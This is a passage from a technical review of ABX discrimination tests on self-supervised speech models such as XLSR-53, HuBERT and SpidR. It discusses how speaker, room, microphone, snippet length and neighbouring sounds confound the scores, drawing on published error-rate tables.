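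Alili came out halfway between the songs and the narrative. This doesn't mean that its snippets have intermediate vectors. Suppose a model encodes only whether a snippet is sung or spoken. A song against the narrative would then score 100%. If A and X come from Alili and B from the narrative, there are four equally likely combinations:

| X | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sung | sung | spoken | correct |
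| sung | spoken | spoken | tie |
| spoken | sung | spoken | wrong |
| spoken | spoken | spoken | tie |

The score is 50% when A and X come from Alili and B from the narrative, and 75% when A and X come from the narrative and B from Alili. Alili would get the same scores against a song, so it would look halfway between narrative and song even though every snippet is clearly one or the other.

The metadata for this series include only the length of each recording and the share of singing in it. They don't include the date, room or microphone, so the two Guqi songs might match because they were recorded in the same session. The difference between singing and speech is probably too large for a shared session to explain, but a shared session could explain the 57% for the Guqi songs.

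### Sentences in one-second snippets

For the third experiment, three Na women recorded the same list of sentences in 2019. Two of them (AS and RS) recorded it twice, and the third (TLT) once. AS also recorded a different list of individual words, each said inside a fixed carrier sentence. In this experiment, Fily and colleagues concentrate on one-second snippets.

| Recordings compared | Gap between the ABX scores |
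|---|---|
| Same list, same woman | 0 to 2 points |
| Same list, different women | 2 to 6 points |
| Different lists, same woman | about 7 points |
| Different lists, different women | about 11 points |

The first two rows come from the French paper. The vectors barely distinguish recordings of the same list, even when the speakers differ, but they distinguish recordings of different lists noticeably better. The effects of speaker and list also seem to add up. The list effect is seven points and the speaker effect is two to six, which would total nine to thirteen, and the observed combined effect is eleven.

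Fily and colleagues interpret the small gaps between speakers as a sign that the model's vectors for short snippets remove information unrelated to language. The French paper also reports that the speaker is extremely clear in 10-second snippets of the same recordings. The model and layer are the same, so the speaker information must already be in the frames and is only harder to detect in a one-second snippet.

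It is less clear what the seven points measure. The triplets compare arbitrary seconds from each recording, not the same sentence in both, so A and X usually contain different words. But any two snippets of the recording with the carrier sentence are likely to share some of the carrier's words, which makes them similar, so the gap may come largely from repetition. As in the earlier example with Tom and Mia, a recording with little variation also scores higher as the source of A and X than as the source of B.

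AS recorded the carrier sentences only once, so the list is also confounded with the session. The session probably does not explain all seven points, because the gaps between two recordings of the same list by one woman were small. As a next step, Fily and colleagues suggest using corpora with marked sentence or phone boundaries, which would allow comparisons of matched sentences.

### Why snippet length changes what the test measures

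The room, the microphone and the speaker's voice affect every frame of a recording in roughly the same way, whereas the speech sounds change about eleven times a second. Pooling over a long snippet therefore keeps information about the room, microphone and voice while averaging out the speech sounds. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) relies on this effect to measure how well audio codecs separate speech from room acoustics. It averages the vectors of each utterance before predicting the speaker and the reverberation, which stay constant within an utterance.

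The size of the effect is easy to calculate for mean pooling. A snippet ten times as long contains about ten times as many speech sounds, which reduces the random variation of its mean by a factor of √10, or 3.2. Suppose the constant parts of two recordings differ by half a standard deviation of the one-second snippets. The formula from the previous section then gives these scores:

| Snippet length | Difference in standard deviations | ABX score |
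|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 | 52% |
| 5 s | 1.1 | 60% |
| 10 s | 1.6 | 68% |
| 20 s | 2.2 | 78% |

The frames are equally different in all four rows. The same model and layer can therefore score 52% at one second and 78% at 20 seconds on the same two voices. In practice the increase levels off, because a speaker's pitch, loudness and distance from the microphone drift slowly during a recording, and this variation doesn't average out.

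Fily and colleagues used maximum pooling, for which the argument is slightly different. Consider a component that is high only during an "s". If an "s" occurs on average once every two seconds, about 39% of one-second snippets contain one, so the component's maximum mainly shows which snippets have an "s". More than 99% of 10-second snippets contain one, so the maximum is high in nearly all of them, and the remaining variation comes from how the voice, the room and the microphone affect the "s".

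A brief difference in content is also diluted in longer snippets. If A and B differ in a single speech sound, that sound makes up about a tenth of a one-second snippet and a hundredth of a 10-second one. But if the difference lasts throughout the recording, as when one recording keeps repeating a carrier sentence, longer snippets should make the two recordings easier to tell apart, as they do for a difference in room. Short snippets are useful for testing segmental content mainly because they weaken the effects of speaker and room, which can otherwise hide a difference in content.

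The scores for the folk tale were hardly better at 20 seconds than at 10. Fily and colleagues attribute this to maximum pooling. A 20-second snippet has 980 frames and the pooled vector has 1,024 components, so each frame supplies on average only 1.04 of the pooled values, compared with about 21 for a one-second snippet.

This calculation shows that pooling loses most of the information about individual frames, but that loss makes the pooled vector good at representing the room. It doesn't explain why the scores should stop rising. Slow drift within each recording would also make them level off. The scores may also have been close to their ceiling, and the estimates are noisier because there are fewer snippets (telling 6 has only 17 at this length). Repeating the test with the mean instead of the maximum would help distinguish these explanations.

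XLSR-53's late layers have a few very large components. If layer 21 already has them, they may determine most of the cosine distances. Running the test again on standardised components would show whether the results for rooms and microphones depend on the large ones.

Snippet length is best varied rather than fixed in advance. A score that rises steeply as snippets lengthen from 1 to 10 seconds indicates a property that lasts through the recording, while a contrast between two words is strongest when the snippet covers only the word.

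### Recordings that would separate the causes

Fily and colleagues note that their speakers are few and all of the same gender, so the finding that speakers are hard to distinguish at one second may not hold when men and women are compared. They also note that they didn't study two properties changing together, such as speaker and room in 10-second snippets. The folk tale was recorded in different rooms but by only one speaker, and the metadata for the phonetic recordings, which do have different speakers, don't list rooms.

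| Question | What the archive lacks | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Room or year? | two kinds of room in one year | the same woman in both rooms within a week |
| Listener or session? | a change of listener with everything else equal | tellings to a native speaker and to the linguist in one room |
| Microphone or position? | two microphones at one distance | both microphones side by side |
| Speaker or room? | several speakers who each use several rooms | each speaker in the same two rooms, including some men |
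| Content or session? | a second session with the carrier sentence | both lists in every session |

One design would answer the first two questions together. The woman would tell the tale twice in each combination of two rooms and two listeners, in mixed order and with the same microphones throughout. Each combination needs two tellings so that A and X can come from different tellings. The eight tellings would take about 70 minutes, since the existing ones average 8.6 minutes. The results would still describe only this woman, and her speech might change with so much repetition, but the design would remove the archive's main confounds.

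A check that takes less work is to also run the test on pauses clipped from the existing recordings. Pauses contain room and microphone noise but no speech, so they cannot show how a speaker adapts to a listener. If tellings 4 and 5 still scored 54% on the pauses while other pairs scored much higher, the recording conditions would be the likelier explanation for their similarity.

*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports results from classifiers trained only on the silent parts of datasets for detecting disorders from speech. On UCLASS, a dataset of stuttered speech, a classifier using wav2vec vectors of silence reached an F1 score of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that were right. Silence can't contain a stutter in the ordinary sense, so the classifier may have been using background noise or other recording artefacts. Removing noise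 from the audio raised the results for some datasets and lowered them for others.

### Do models learn to encode the microphone?

A high microphone score doesn't show that a network learned anything about microphones during training. Havard, Hassamal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploration de la séparation en langues dans les modèles de traitement*, citing the work on Na and Naxi as a reason. They interviewed 16 people in Mauritius, each in Mauritian Creole, French and English, and recorded every session with two or three microphones at once. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 model from scratch on 406 hours of Mauritian news broadcasts and kept an untrained copy with random weights.

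For each utterance, they averaged the frame vectors and trained linear classifiers to identify the microphone, the speaker's gender, the speaker and the language. The classifiers identified the microphone more than 90% of the time at every layer of the trained network and more than 80% of the time with the untrained one, compared with a third of the time by guessing. For language, accuracy in the untrained network was at chance in all but the first layers, while the trained network reached about 80% at layers 8 and 9.

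Havard and colleagues conclude that the network retains information about microphones and learns to separate languages. Even random filters preserve much of what distinguishes microphones, such as the relative strength of high and low frequencies. One cluster in a plot of the vectors came from a session in which someone had accidentally set the recording level too low.

The folk tale experiment has no such control, so a network with random weights might score just as high on the two microphones. Running the same triplets through an untrained copy would test whether training made the model more or less sensitive to rooms or microphones. Training may partly suppress microphone information in the layers that best separate languages, since the trained network's microphone accuracy was lowest in layer 8, where its language accuracy was near its peak.

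Networks trained on transcripts also retain information about recording conditions. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a probe could tell clean from noisy speech with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27 of the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser. Noise shouldn't affect a recogniser's transcripts, but this evidently doesn't require removing information about the noise from its internal vectors.

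Microphone effects can be small on average but large for a particular device. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) compared voice disorder detectors on matched and mismatched microphones. With mismatched microphones, the mean accuracy over the two classes fell by 2.7 points for wav2vec vectors and 2.5 points for HuBERT vectors, and 10% and 7% of decisions changed, respectively. For one phone, the Moto G9, the loss reached 12.5 points, probably because its microphone strongly weakens frequencies between 500 and 2,000 Hz. Training the networks to give similar vectors for different microphones improved the average result for both networks. An ABX score for a single pair of microphones, such as the headset and the table microphone, is therefore weak evidence about other pairs.

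A network can also be trained specifically to represent rooms from speech. In *Room Impulse Response Embeddings for Speech Enhancement in Noisy and Reverberant Environments*, Meise and Haeb-Umbach (2026) trained one to represent a room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single click, from one microphone's recording of speech. Its vectors were good enough to estimate acoustic properties of the room and to improve a program that cleans up reverberant speech. They describe robustness to noise as an open problem for self-supervised features. This matters for ABX tests of rooms because real rooms usually differ in noise as well as echo.

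Comparisons between corpora have the same confounds as the archive. *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets* (2026) studied whether models can detect when an adult is talking to a child. Loudness and voice quality mattered more in a corpus of day-long recordings from everyday life than in one with more studio-like audio. The paper notes that the recording environment, as well as the speech itself, may account for part of this difference.

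### Native and non-native French

After the ABX study, part of the same team studied variation in pronunciation. In *Investigating speaker pronunciation variability in speech embeddings*, Fily, Adda-Decker and Wisniewski (2026) compared sentences read aloud by native and non-native speakers of French. According to LPP's *Exploring pronunciation variation in an AI representation paradigm* (2025), the announcement of a talk on the project at a phonetics laboratory, the non-native speakers' first language was Russian and the analysis used whole words.

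The method aligns XLSR-53's frames for two recordings of the same words by dynamic time warping and uses the resulting distance directly, without pooling each snippet or running an ABX test. The study then compares these distances with experts' detailed phonetic transcriptions. One aim was to find out whether a change of speaker affects XLSR-53's vectors less than classical mel-frequency coefficients, relative to the variation within one speaker.

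The distances were meaningfully related to phonetic differences, but the unprocessed vectors still depended on the speaker. This complicates the finding that speakers were hard to distinguish in one-second snippets of Na. In those triplets, A, B and X mostly contained different words, and that variation could hide differences between voices. Aligning recordings of the same words removes most of that variation, so the speaker's effect on the vectors can be seen.

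Fily and colleagues also normalised the timing of the recordings, which let them separate fluency (how smoothly someone speaks) from accuracy (how closely the sounds match the expected pronunciation). But they couldn't easily separate a speaker's accent from that speaker's other characteristics. In *L'accent comme structure géométrique persistante dans les représentations de la parole*, Khaous and Wisniewski examined the layers of wav2vec 2.0 on the Speech Accent Archive and also describe accent as a structure that persists in the representations.

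## Phone tests within and across speakers

Most published ABX scores come from one test, which measures how well a model separates speech sounds and how much a change of voice interferes. The Zero Resource Speech Challenge made it the standard. ON is the middle phone of a triphone, and BY includes the phones before and after it. If A is Mia's "beg" and B is her "bag", X is another "beg" from Mia in the within-speaker version, where speaker is in BY, and Tom's "beg" in the across-speaker version, where speaker is in ACROSS. The gap is the across-speaker error rate minus the within-speaker error rate, and it is usually attributed to the change of voice.

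The first challenge ran in 2015. The 2017 challenge covered English, French, Mandarin, German and Wolof, with test audio in files of 1, 10 and 120 seconds. The 2021 benchmark used LibriSpeech and scored clean recordings separately from a harder subset called "other". Hallap, Dupoux and Dunbar (2022), in *Evaluating context-invariance in unsupervised speech representations*, write that the organisers used whole triphones to avoid very short snippets and because they did not want to require a phone to have the same representation whatever its neighbours.

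### What a change of voice costs

*MauBERT* took HuBERT-base, which had learned only from English, and trained it further on 788 hours of phone-labeled speech in 55 languages. The MauBERT-phone version learned to predict the phones directly. The table gives the paper's recent ABX error rates on triphones, averaged over five languages that were not in the added training data: Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. XEUS is a much larger network whose training data covered thousands of languages, including these five.

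| Representation | Within speaker | Across speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-frequency coefficients | 20.00% | 29.00% | 9.00 |
| HuBERT-base | 6.77% | 8.18% | 1.41 |
| XEUS | 6.14% | 7.15% | 1.01 |
| MauBERT-phone | 5.42% | 6.46% | 1.04 |

The developers chose each network's layer using scores on these same languages, which makes all the networks look slightly better than they are. On the 10-second files of the 2017 challenge, with the layers already fixed, HuBERT-base had error rates of 5.31% within speakers and 6.21% across speakers, and MauBERT-phone had 4.68% and 5.58%. The difference between within-speaker and across-speaker error is 0.90 points for both networks, so the extra training made phones easier to separate without making the network less sensitive to the speaker's voice.

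The gap in percentage points between within-speaker and across-speaker error rates tends to shrink as the error rates approach zero, so part of the difference between the classical features and the networks comes from the networks' lower error rates. The one-number model from the section on computing scores roughly corrects for this. It converts the error rates of the mel-frequency coefficients into category means 2.35 standard deviations apart within speakers and 1.8 across speakers. For HuBERT-base, the separation falls only from 3.7 to 3.5, so the networks are less sensitive to a new voice even after the correction.

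The gap also grows when people speak casually. On read English and French, HuBERT-base had error rates of 4.71% within speakers and 6.24% across speakers. On recorded conversations, the figures were 9.41% and 12.48%, so both the error rates and the gap doubled.

Differences in voice explain only part of the gap. The recordings for the five languages in the table come from Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves, as LibriSpeech's readers do, so a change of speaker usually also means a change of room and microphone. The two versions of the test can also contain different triplets. A within-speaker triplet needs one speaker who said the same triphone twice, whereas an across-speaker triplet needs it only once from each of two speakers, so rare triphones may appear only in the across-speaker version. Computing both error rates on the triphones that occur in both versions would remove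 this difference, but not the change in recording conditions.

### An early test of recording conditions

In their 2014 study of noisy and filtered speech, Schatz and colleagues measured how much a change of recording conditions alone degrades classical features. They used 1,709 syllables spoken by three men and three women inside a carrier sentence, and X always came from a different speaker than A and B. For the noise tests, they added the same noise at the same level to all three snippets. For the filter tests, they emphasised either the low or the high frequencies in all three snippets, only in X, or only in A and B.

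These are ABX error rates for four of the 17 feature types. FDLP fits a smooth curve to the energy in each frequency channel over time, and "compressed" means that the loudness range is reduced.

| Features | Clean | Added noise | Same filter on A, B and X | Filter differs between X and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrum | 25.9% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 43.0% |
| Compressed MFC | 20.6% | 31.0% | 28.3% | 42.7% |
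| RASTA | 27.0% | 33.5% | 27.6% | 28.8% |
| Compressed FDLP | 23.4% | 31.0% | 23.5% | 24.2% |

Compressed MFC had the lowest error rate on clean speech, but its error rate was 14.4 points higher when X was filtered differently from the other two snippets than when all three were filtered. For compressed FDLP, the increase was only 0.7 points. Compressed FDLP would rank ahead of compressed MFC in a test across microphones, despite its higher error rate on clean speech.

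The study also found that RASTA made phones almost no easier to match across talkers when the syllables were cut from sentences. The 2013 finding of a benefit came from syllables recorded in isolation. Among the noises, white noise did the most harm to the plain mel spectrum, but other features compensated for it more easily than for the other noises, such as babble.

The 14-point loss suggests that equipment could account for a good part of the nine-point gap for mel-frequency coefficients in the table from *MauBERT*. Neither the 2017 challenge nor the 2021 benchmark can test this, because neither has a version that changes the microphone but keeps the speaker. The noise tests always used the same noise in A, B and X, so they measure how well phones can be told apart in noise, not how well X can be matched when the noise changes.

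### When the neighbouring sounds change

Besides the triphone tests, *MauBERT* reports tests on the middle phone alone, with and without matched neighbours:

| Representation | Same neighbours, within speaker | Same neighbours, across speaker | Any neighbours, within speaker | Any neighbours, across speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-frequency coefficients | 13.23% | 22.36% | 18.05% | 26.33% |
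| HuBERT-base | 3.77% | 4.92% | 8.55% | 9.19% |
| XEUS | 3.58% | 4.52% | 9.28% | 9.45% |
| MauBERT-phone | 2.96% | 3.79% | 5.49% | 6.12% |

When the neighbouring phones are matched, the test is easier on single phones than on triphones for every model, probably because the frames around the contrasting phone add variation without helping to decide the triplet.

HuBERT-base has an error rate of 3.77% when the speaker is the same and the neighbouring phones match. Changing the speaker adds 1.15 points, while dropping the match between neighbours adds 4.78, about four times as much. Dropping the match still adds 4.27 points if the speaker has already changed. For mel-frequency coefficients, changing the speaker has the larger effect, adding 9.13 points compared with 4.82 for dropping the match.

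Letting the neighbouring sounds vary therefore raises the error rate by the same number of points for HuBERT-base and the classical features, but the same rise is a larger loss of separation when the error rate is low. In the one-number model, HuBERT-base's separation falls from 4.4 to 3.5 standard deviations, and that of the classical features from 2.9 to 2.5. HuBERT's training has greatly reduced the effect of the voice, but not the effect of neighbouring sounds. The error rate of MauBERT-phone, which was trained to give a phone the same label everywhere, rises by only 2.53 points.

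The test with any neighbours is hard because a phone's neighbours affect both its sound and a Transformer's frames for it, and the test doesn't control for them, just as the office and hall example didn't control for the room. If A is the vowel of "beg", X the vowel of "set" and B the vowel of "sat", X has the same neighbours as B, which favours the wrong answer. In other triplets, the neighbours favour the right answer.

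Hallap and colleagues adapted this version of the test from the 2021 benchmark. They cut out single phones instead of triphones, and compared results when the neighbouring phones had to match with results when they were unrestricted. They ran the test on the networks teams had submitted to the challenge. These are some of the error rates on clean speech. CPC belongs to the older family of networks that predict upcoming frames.

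| Representation | Same neighbours, within speaker | Same neighbours, across speaker | Any neighbours, within speaker | Any neighbours, across speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 1.56% | 2.13% | 7.26% | 8.04% |
| CPC | 1.99% | 2.72% | 7.15% | 7.29% |
| Spectrogram | 12.41% | 19.09% | 21.13% | 24.85% |

HuBERT's 1.56% error rate rises by 0.6 points when the speaker changes, by 1.5 points on the harder "other" recordings, and by 5.7 points when the neighbouring sounds can vary freely. Hallap and colleagues conclude that neighbouring sounds are the largest source of instability in these networks and that they affect the best networks disproportionately.

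The second conclusion depends on the scale. HuBERT's error rate is multiplied by 4.7 and the spectrogram's by 1.7, but the spectrogram's rises by more percentage points, 8.7 against 5.7. The one-number model supports Hallap and colleagues' conclusion, since the separation falls by about 1.6 standard deviations for HuBERT and 0.7 for the spectrogram. They suspect that the training objectives encourage networks to do well when the neighbouring phones match.

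They also considered a more mundane explanation, that a network might represent the phones in the right order but slightly early or late, so that the frames cut out for one phone belong partly to the next. Matched neighbours would hide this. To test for such shifts, they replaced dynamic time warping, which can absorb small ones, with a weighted average that emphasises the middle of the snippet and can't. As a check, they deliberately shifted the transcriptions, and the error rates generally rose, as expected. For the networks, the change of method altered the error rate with any neighbours by less than a tenth, far too little to explain the loss.

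In their last experiment, Hallap and colleagues tested whether this matters for words. If the sounds of a word change with the words around it, two recordings of the same word should have less similar vectors. They averaged the frames of each word into one vector and used mean average precision, the summary figure from the same/different task, to measure how well the vectors grouped recordings of the same word. They then made each network more dependent on context by replacing every frame with the average of 3, 5 or 7 neighbouring frames.

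| Across speakers, clean speech | Same neighbours, error rate | Any neighbours, error rate | Word precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 2.13% | 8.04% | 48.3% |
| HuBERT, 7-frame average | 3.20% | 15.34% | 42.9% |
| CPC | 2.72% | 7.29% | 32.9% |
| CPC, 7-frame average | 3.05% | 9.34% | 31.7% |

Within each network, word vectors were less consistent when frames depended more on their neighbours. The drop in word precision is modest because averaging over seven frames hardly changes the mean of a whole word. Most frames only swap information with other frames of the same word, and in a word of 15 frames, about 11% of the smoothed mean comes from frames outside it. The experiment therefore shows that leakage from adjacent words makes word vectors less stable, but it provides less evidence about variation inside a word.

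The relationship does not hold between networks. CPC has a lower error rate than HuBERT when the neighbouring phones can vary, but its word precision is much worse, so a context test can't replace a word test when choosing between models.

### From continuous vectors to tokens

Newer networks have reduced the voice gap further. In *SpidR*, Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict codes at several of its layers at once. *GSLM2* reports the results of SpidR 2.0. All the networks in this table learned from the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and the ABX error rates are averages over LibriSpeech's clean and "other" recordings. SpidR grew out of DinoSR. Spin is a further round of training designed to make vectors depend less on the speaker.

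| Network | Within speaker | Across speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 3.82% | 5.25% | 1.43 |
| DinoSR | 4.58% | 6.02% | 1.44 |
| SpidR | 3.53% | 4.31% | 0.78 |
| HuBERT with Spin | 2.97% | 3.57% | 0.60 |
| SpidR 2.0 | 2.54% | 3.13% | 0.59 |

SpidR 2.0 has the same gap as HuBERT with Spin, even though none of its training is aimed at speakers. The gap is much larger on the harder "other" speech than on clean speech, at 1.21 points versus 0.34 for SpidR and 2.23 versus 0.63 for HuBERT. Such a difference would be expected if variation in equipment and noise contributes to the gap.

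Replacing the vectors with tokens raises the error rate. Averaged over both speaker conditions, HuBERT's error rate rises from 4.5% to 7.3% with 256 tokens. SpidR's rises from 3.9% to 6.3% with the codes it learned in training, and to 7.2% with codes from k-means, a standard clustering method. SpidR 2.0's tokens have an error rate of 5.6%, against 2.8% for its vectors, though the tokens come from layer 7 and the vectors from layer 10.

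Most of the loss seems to come from the final step, which picks a single code. Before that step, SpidR computes a probability for each of its 256 codes. Poli and colleagues also ran the ABX test on these probabilities, and the average error rate was 3.6%, slightly lower than for the vectors. The gap was 0.72 points, close to the 0.78 for the vectors. For DinoSR, the gap halved, from 1.4 to 0.7. The test on probabilities uses a different distance formula, which may explain some of the change.

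For the tokens, both papers average the within-speaker and across-speaker error rates into one figure, which hides the gap between them. In principle, replacing a vector with a code can narrow this gap by erasing small differences between voices, or widen it by exaggerating them. Suppose a single number encodes the vowel, with speaker 1's "beg" at 1.0, speaker 1's "bag" at 4.0 and speaker 2's "beg" at 1.4. If the boundary between two codes is at 2.5, both recordings of "beg" get the same token, and the change of voice has no effect. A larger codebook might have another boundary at 1.2. All three recordings then get different tokens, every distance is 1, and the triplet is a tie, although the two recordings of "beg" were clearly closer before quantization.

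Tokens also lose phone distinctions when the speaker stays the same. In *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026) trained HuBERT networks on English and French and used only within-speaker tests. The error rate was 11.6% for the vectors and 20.3% for tokens from a list of 50. So a rise in the average token error rate does not by itself show that speaker identity has become a bigger problem.

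Developers use these scores partly to choose tokens for spoken language models, which learn to predict the next token of speech as text models predict the next word. Poli and colleagues found that low ABX error rates strongly predicted how well such models distinguished real words from invented ones, such as "brick" from "blick", and grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *GSLM2*, however, ABX was the weakest of six predictors across successive versions of the network. Among the layers of SpidR 2.0, earlier layers had higher ABX error rates but gave better results on words and grammar. Word precision was a better predictor. An ABX score can rule out a network that confuses phones, but it is a poor way to choose among layers that already separate them well.

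### What a small gap leaves open

A small gap between within-speaker and across-speaker error rates is evidence that phone distinctions survive a change of voice. The vectors may still encode the speaker, because a new voice can lengthen X's distances to A and B almost equally. The large gap for mel-frequency coefficients means that a change of voice moves them in ways that resemble a change of phone, as when a different vocal cavity shifts the formants. It doesn't mean that they contain more information about the speaker than a network's representations do.

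Poli and colleagues conclude from a plot of SpidR's vectors that speaker information can't be read from them directly, which is a stronger claim than the gap between within- and across-speaker scores supports. They averaged the frames of each of some 15,000 phones and reduced the results to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours together. The points clustered by phone but not by the speaker's gender. This shows that phone affects which vectors are neighbours more than gender does, but a two-dimensional plot can miss speaker information in the full 768 dimensions.

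A classifier and an ABX test can give very different results on the same networks. De Seyssel and colleagues' bilingual networks are an example, though for language instead of speaker. A simple classifier told English utterances from French ones with an error rate below 1%, while an ABX test ON language, with a different speaker for X, had an error rate of 27%. The classifier could rely on the directions that separated the languages, whereas the ABX distances combined all directions.

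## Speaker tests beside phone tests

The most direct way to measure how strongly a model's vectors separate voices is to make the speaker the ON condition. In 2025, Poli and colleagues demonstrated fastabx by running a speaker test and a phone test on every layer of HuBERT-base and WavLM-base. They used the clean and the harder "other" recordings from LibriSpeech's development sets, and plotted one error rate against the other.

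The phone test had the speaker and the neighbouring sounds in BY. The speaker test had the phone and its neighbours in BY. The two tests can therefore share two of their three snippets:

| Test | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Mia, "beg" 1 | Mia, "bag" | Mia, "beg" 2 |
| Speaker | Mia, "beg" 1 | Tom, "beg" | Mia, "beg" 2 |

The distance from X to A is the same in both rows, and depends on how much Mia's "beg" varies between recordings. The phone test compares this variation with the effect of changing the vowel, and the speaker test compares it with the effect of changing the voice. One error rate can fall without the other rising. For example, a layer that gave nearly identical vectors to all of Mia's recordings of "beg" could pass both tests.

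### Layer by layer

In HuBERT and WavLM, however, the two error rates mostly move in opposite directions, with phone errors falling and speaker errors rising in deeper layers. Speaker error rates in the plot range from roughly 10% to 40%, and phone error rates from roughly 2% to 14%. In the one-number model, a speaker error rate of 10% corresponds to voices about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and 40% to voices about 1.1 apart. So even the layers with the most speaker errors retain some information about the voice in snippets lasting a fraction of a second.

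*Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023) argues that such a trade-off is unavoidable, because grouping recordings by speaker means ignoring the phone and vice versa. For every phone in two corpora, TIMIT and L2Arctic, the paper ranked all the other phones by their distance from it. Its statistic is close to an ABX score with no BY or ACROSS conditions, but it counts whichever direction is more common, so it can't fall below 50%. In the six networks tested, representations that grouped phones well tended to group speakers poorly.

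Part of this trade-off comes from the test. In the introduction's first example, speaker 1's "beg" was at (1, 1), speaker 1's "bag" at (4, 1) and speaker 2's "beg" at (1, 3). If X is speaker 1's "beg" and nothing is in BY, A can be speaker 1's "bag", at a distance of 3, and B speaker 2's "beg", at a distance of 2, so the speaker triplet fails. If the word is in BY, A has to be another "beg" from speaker 1, which lies close to (1, 1), and the triplet succeeds even though the vectors are the same. Poli and colleagues matched the phones, so we can learn something about the networks from their opposing trends that we could not learn from the 2023 statistic.

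The trends also don't apply to every network. In the 2023 comparison, speakers became harder to separate with depth in HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, but easier to separate in the last layers of wav2vec 2.0. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) traced the difference to HuBERT's training in rounds. In the first round, the network learns to predict clusters of mel-frequency coefficients. A new network then learns from scratch to predict clusters of the first network's vectors.

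Huo and Dunbar trained HuBERT for one, two and three rounds. They also trained one-round and two-round versions on wav2vec 2.0's task, which is to pick the right code out of a set that also contains wrong ones. They measured speaker information with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of a layer's components that correlate best with the speaker labels. After one round, the correlation was highest in the final layers. After two rounds it dropped sharply there, and after three it dropped further, while the correlation with words rose. Changing the task had no comparable effect. A wav2vec 2.0 network trained for as many steps as two HuBERT rounds combined still resembled a one-round HuBERT.

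Two reasons have been suggested why the network captures speaker information less well than phonetic information. The input mel-frequency coefficients already contain relatively little speaker information, and each training recording has only one speaker, so the network never has to compare voices.

In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the layers of 11 networks and found that the larger networks regained speaker information in their deep layers. The last layer therefore cannot be assumed to be free of speaker information, and a speaker test on HuBERT-base is weak evidence about larger models of the same kind.

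### Training a network to ignore the voice

Poli and colleagues also tested both networks after Spin, a short extra round of training that Chang, Liu and Glass (2023) introduced in *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering*. Spin makes an altered copy of each recording by scaling its pitch and formants and applying a random equaliser, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The words and their timing stay the same, but the voice sounds like someone else's.

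The network produces a vector for each frame of both versions. Spin compares each vector with a list of learned codes and turns the similarities into probabilities. The network is trained to predict each version's probabilities from the matching frame of the other version, which it can do well only if the two versions get similar vectors. Giving every frame the same code could also make the predictions accurate, so Spin adjusts the target probabilities to keep all the codes in use.

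Spin changes only the last two of the 12 layers, and takes 45 minutes on one graphics processor. These are the phone error rates that Chang and colleagues report for each network's best layer, using 2,048 codes:

| Network | Within speaker, clean | Within speaker, "other" | Across speaker, "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 3.07% | 3.90% | 6.19% |
| HuBERT with Spin | 2.44% | 3.00% | 3.76% |
| WavLM | 2.73% | 3.41% | 4.95% |
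| WavLM with Spin | 2.75% | 3.33% | 4.17% |

With Spin, HuBERT's error rate on the "other" recordings fell by 2.4 points across speakers but only 0.9 within speakers. WavLM's fell by 0.8 points across speakers and hardly changed within them. This would be expected if Spin mainly removes the effect of the voice, but a smaller gap between across-speaker and within-speaker errors in a phone test can't confirm that by itself.

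In Poli and colleagues' plot, the HuBERT and WavLM networks with Spin follow the same path as the original networks up to layer 10, then move towards higher speaker error rates. A lower phone error together with a higher speaker error is good evidence that the speaker's voice contributes less to the distances.

Chang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify speakers from each layer and found that accuracy fell to about 10% in the last layer. They describe this as successfully removing speaker identity, but some information about the speaker remains. The benchmark they used, SUPERB, takes its speakers from a corpus of 1,251 people, so guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

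### Voice and equipment

LibriSpeech's readers recorded themselves, so the speaker test also measures differences between their rooms and microphones. This probably explains part of the low error rate in the first layers, since even a random network preserves much of what distinguishes microphones.

Spin makes it harder to separate the effects of speaker and recording equipment, because its random equaliser strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, as a microphone does. The training therefore teaches a network to ignore differences in equipment as well as differences in pitch and formants. If the speaker error rises after Spin, either kind of invariance could be responsible, though the name "speaker-invariant" describes only the second.

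Spin's alterations could separate voice differences from recording differences. In one test, A and X would be two unaltered takes of the same word by Mia, and B would be a copy of A with only the pitch and formants scaled. In a second test, B would instead be a copy of A that had only been through the equaliser. Running both tests with and without Spin would show how much it reduces each kind of difference, though artificial changes can't stand in for real speakers.

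The 2023 study found the same decline in speaker scores in the deeper layers of HuBERT and WavLM on TIMIT, whose speakers all recorded in a booth with the same type of microphone. This is some evidence that those layers keep less information about the voice itself. It is still unknown how much of the LibriSpeech speaker score comes from equipment. Taking A and X from different book chapters would reduce the influence of any single recording session, but a reader who always used the same microphone at the same desk would still be easy to recognise from the recording conditions.

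Another approach is to keep the test recordings fixed and change the model. De Seyssel, Wisniewski and Dupoux (2022), in *Is the Language Familiarity Effect gradual?*, did this to study the known tendency of listeners to tell voices apart better in their native language. They represented each utterance as an i-vector, using an older method that needs no labels and summarises the utterance's sound statistics in one vector. For each pair of languages, they trained one model per language and ran the speaker test on both languages with both models. All three utterances in a triplet were in the same language.

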